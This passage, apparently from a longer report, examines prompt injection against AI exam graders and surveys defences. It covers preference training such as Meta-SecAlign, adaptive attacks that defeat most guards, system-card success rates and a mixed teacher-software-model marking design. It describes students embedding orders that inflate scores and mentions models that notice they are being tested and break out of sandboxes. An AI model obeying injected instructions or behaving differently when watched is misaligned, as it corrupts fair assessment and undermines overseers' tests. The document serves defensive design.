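Context minimisation protects graders less than it seems to, because a model still has to read the submitted answer. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The program turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply. A grader could similarly use a model to extract a few facts from an answer, delete the answer and score the facts. But an attacker can get that model to report facts that aren't there.

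Of the paper's ten case studies, the closest to an exam grader is a program that screens résumés. In one version, a separate model reads each résumé and returns either a score or fixed fields such as years of experience, and the program then ranks the candidates. This prevents an instruction in one résumé from making the model ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, by contrast, one model read all ten applications together.

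Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious résumé can still raise its own rank, but add that an applicant could achieve the same with a particularly good-looking résumé. This offers limited reassurance, because a good-looking résumé normally requires either real qualifications or false claims that an employer can check. Applied to an exam, the argument would be that the student could have earned the same marks by writing a good answer, but the exam is meant to test whether the student can do that.

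Another of their suggestions, making the model cite the passage in a document that supports each claim, carries over better. A grader could be required to quote the words that earn each mark, and ordinary code could check that those words appear in the answer. The spoon answer doesn't include the point that both spoons have the same temperature, so a model that awarded this mark would have to quote something irrelevant. The code wouldn't detect that, but a teacher could compare the quoted sentence with the criterion in seconds. An attacker can adapt to this as well, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out for product reviews.

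### Training a model to prefer the operator's task

If the model's verdict is the weak point, developers can try to train the model to ignore orders in the text it is judging. *SecAlign* (2024) does this by showing a model pairs of replies and training it to prefer one of them. Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), builds each pair in four steps:

1. Take an ordinary task consisting of an instruction and some data, such as a review to summarise.
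2. Take a second task and insert it at a random position in the data.
3. Have the untrained model answer each task separately. The reply to the first task is the good one, and the reply to the second is the bad one.
4. Train the model on the poisoned prompt to make the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely.

The recipe determines in advance which reply is better, so people don't have to judge. Using the model's own replies also keeps training from changing the model's style or knowledge.

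The fourth step uses a standard method, direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(g)/π₀(g)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] ).

π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the good and bad replies, and π₀ denotes those probabilities before training. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one.

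This training should make an agent less likely to follow hidden instructions, but it gives no guarantee, so it makes sense only as an addition to a fixed plan and limited permissions. It also addresses the right problem for a grader, but the training examples insert instructions for a different task. A list of fabricated grading examples or a note that a professor has approved the answer contains no second task. Training a grader on such cases would require separate pairs, in which the good reply is the score for the clean answer and the bad reply is the inflated score. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a judge on empty openings labelled as wrong.

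### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers have tested most published defences against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of the 12. The original tests had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

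On a benchmark for agents, Meta-SecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of attacks designed to get past it. Two ways of wording the prompt let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks and more than 95% of the designed ones. PIGuard, the guard model that did best in Li and colleagues' grading tests, let through fewer of the designed attacks than the other guards did, but still 71%. In the grading tests, where the injected orders weren't designed to get past PIGuard, they raised only 8% of scores. The tasks differ, so the 71% and 8% aren't directly comparable.

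These rates don't predict what would happen in an exam, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, some of whom could see how the guard had rated their text. A student usually has one attempt and sees at most a mark. But only one person has to find a text that works. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed block of text can raise marks on many different answers, so a student could copy one from a website without understanding it.

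All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested depend on a model either resisting an attack or recognising it. They did not test CaMeL or any other design that fixes the actions in advance, so their results are not evidence against such designs. They still recommend guards as one part of a defence, because guards are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### What the system cards measure

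AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model, and some of these give success rates for prompt injection. The table combines figures from several reports. For the two OpenAI models, "direct" means a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and "indirect" means the attack arrives through a tool.

| Model and date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
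| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| | The same, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct | 0.05% |
| | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
| | Indirect | 2.87% |

In the Claude figures, which come from VentureBeat, the same model resisted every attack in one setting and usually failed in another, so a single number is a poor measure of a model's resistance. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Yet about a fifth of the cases survived all 200 attempts, so some situations must be far harder to attack than others, and the average rate is a poor estimate for both the easy and the hard ones.

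Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had done better than any model so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness of 99.99% and 97.13%, which gives the GPT-6 Sol attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same tests as in August, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months. TechRepublic cautions that the August percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

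The very low rates for direct attacks also need careful interpretation, because the test resembles the training. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to find weaknesses, generated the direct attacks in the August test, and OpenAI also uses it to train its production models. Training against GPT-Red is still better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection searched for new attacks as it went along, and even this protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

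Gavish (2026) writes of Gemini, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested Model Armor, a Google guard product, with an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the main model. Over 90% of their adapted attacks got past Model Armor.

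Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November 2026, described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the new Claude models voice suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic thinks this makes their test results a weaker guide to how they will act in real use.

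An operator can't directly apply any of these rates to a grader. If the rubric is in the system prompt and the student's answer is the user's message, an instruction in the answer resembles OpenAI's direct test. If the program sends the rubric and the answer in one message, the attack fits neither test. The tests also count only whether an attack reached its goal, while a grader's error can be as small as half a mark.

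### A grader with several sources of marks

Since any model might be manipulated, an operator can instead limit how many marks depend on it. The ninth-grade rubric from the Estonian essay exam provides realistic numbers. It has nine criteria worth up to 3 marks each, in three groups: content and structure (12 marks), vocabulary and syntax (6), and orthography and formatting (9).

Scoring each criterion separately within a fixed range is a sensible start because it rules out impossible scores, such as the 94 out of 10 in Taiwan, and lets a teacher see where the marks came from. It doesn't stop an ordinary injection, because the model reads the same essay for every criterion. The Estonian test used separate prompts and fixed ranges, and the injected sentence still raised all 100 scores.

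A stronger design divides the marks between three sources:

- Ordinary software that counts errors decides the 9 marks for orthography and formatting. It will make some mistakes, but it can't follow an order, because an injected sentence is only one more sentence to check.
- A teacher who can't see the model's marks scores the 12 marks for content. The model scores them too, and the program averages the two totals if they differ by 3 or less. If they differ by more, a second teacher marks the whole essay and the program discards the model's marks.
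- The model alone decides the 6 marks for vocabulary and syntax.

Suppose an essay deserves 17 marks: 7 for content, 4 for vocabulary and syntax, and 6 for orthography and formatting. If the model obeys a demand for full marks, it gives 12 for content while the teacher gives 7. The difference of 5 triggers the review, and the student gains nothing. A more careful attack would raise the model's content mark only to 10. The average of the two content marks would then be 8.5, a gain of 1.5. The attack could also add the 2 missing marks for vocabulary and syntax, for a total gain of 3.5.

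More generally, if *T* is the largest difference that doesn't trigger a review and *v* is the deserved mark for vocabulary and syntax, then

greatest gain = *T*/2 + (6 − *v*),

assuming that the teacher's content mark is right. With *T* = 3, the gain can't exceed 7.5 marks for any essay, and only an essay that deserves nothing for vocabulary and syntax could gain that much.

This estimate of marking time assumes that a teacher needs 4 minutes to score the content of a short essay and 10 minutes to mark all of it. It takes the review rate from Estonia's upper-secondary exam, which has a 30% rule for calling in a third rater. On 12 marks, 30% is 3.6, which matches a limit of 3. Karjus and colleagues report that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third rater in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. At the higher rate, 1,000 essays would take 1,000 × 4 + 85 × 10 = 4,850 minutes, or about 81 hours.

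| Who marks the essay | Gain from a demand for full marks | Gain from a careful attack | Teachers' hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model and software | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Model, software and teacher | 0 | 3.5 | 81 |
| One teacher alone | 0 | 0 | 167 |

The third design takes about half as long as marking by hand and limits the careful attack to 13% of the scale. The real number of reviews would probably be higher, because a teacher and a model may disagree more often than two trained raters, especially about only part of an essay.

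Lowering the limit would reduce the gain from an attack but require more reviews. With *T* = 1, the careful attack would gain 2.5 marks instead of 3.5. If the review rate rose to 30% as a result, review time would increase to about 117 hours.

Blunt attacks also take up teachers' time even when they fail. If 44% of students tried one, as in the Taiwanese course's second homework, and each attempt triggered a review, teachers would spend about 148 hours in total, nearly as long as marking everything by hand. A rule penalising visible instructions might reduce the number of attempts, since the teacher reads every essay for content and would see the instructions.

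The review protects less well against injections in good essays. If an essay deserves 9 for content, a demand for full marks creates a difference of only 3, which is too small to send the essay to a second teacher. A disagreement also isn't evidence of cheating, since human raters often disagree without any attack. Their marks can change on appeal too. In Estonia in 2024, 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

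### What the EU requires of exam graders

The EU's AI Act will soon require some human involvement in grading. It classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so they need risk management, good data governance, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Karjus and colleagues conclude that fully automated grading of high-stakes exams, without meaningful human control, is not acceptable under these rules. In their reading, teachers or trained assessors must remain responsible for the final score, and the model's output can only support their decision.

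These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that this amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for this category of high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

Under Karjus and colleagues' reading, the only change the three-source grader would need is to let the teacher correct the 6 marks for vocabulary and syntax, which currently go from the model to the gradebook unchecked. Asking the teacher only to approve the model's marks would be a weak safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and the same could easily happen with a long list of plausible marks. Having the teacher record a mark before seeing the model's would prevent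 this.
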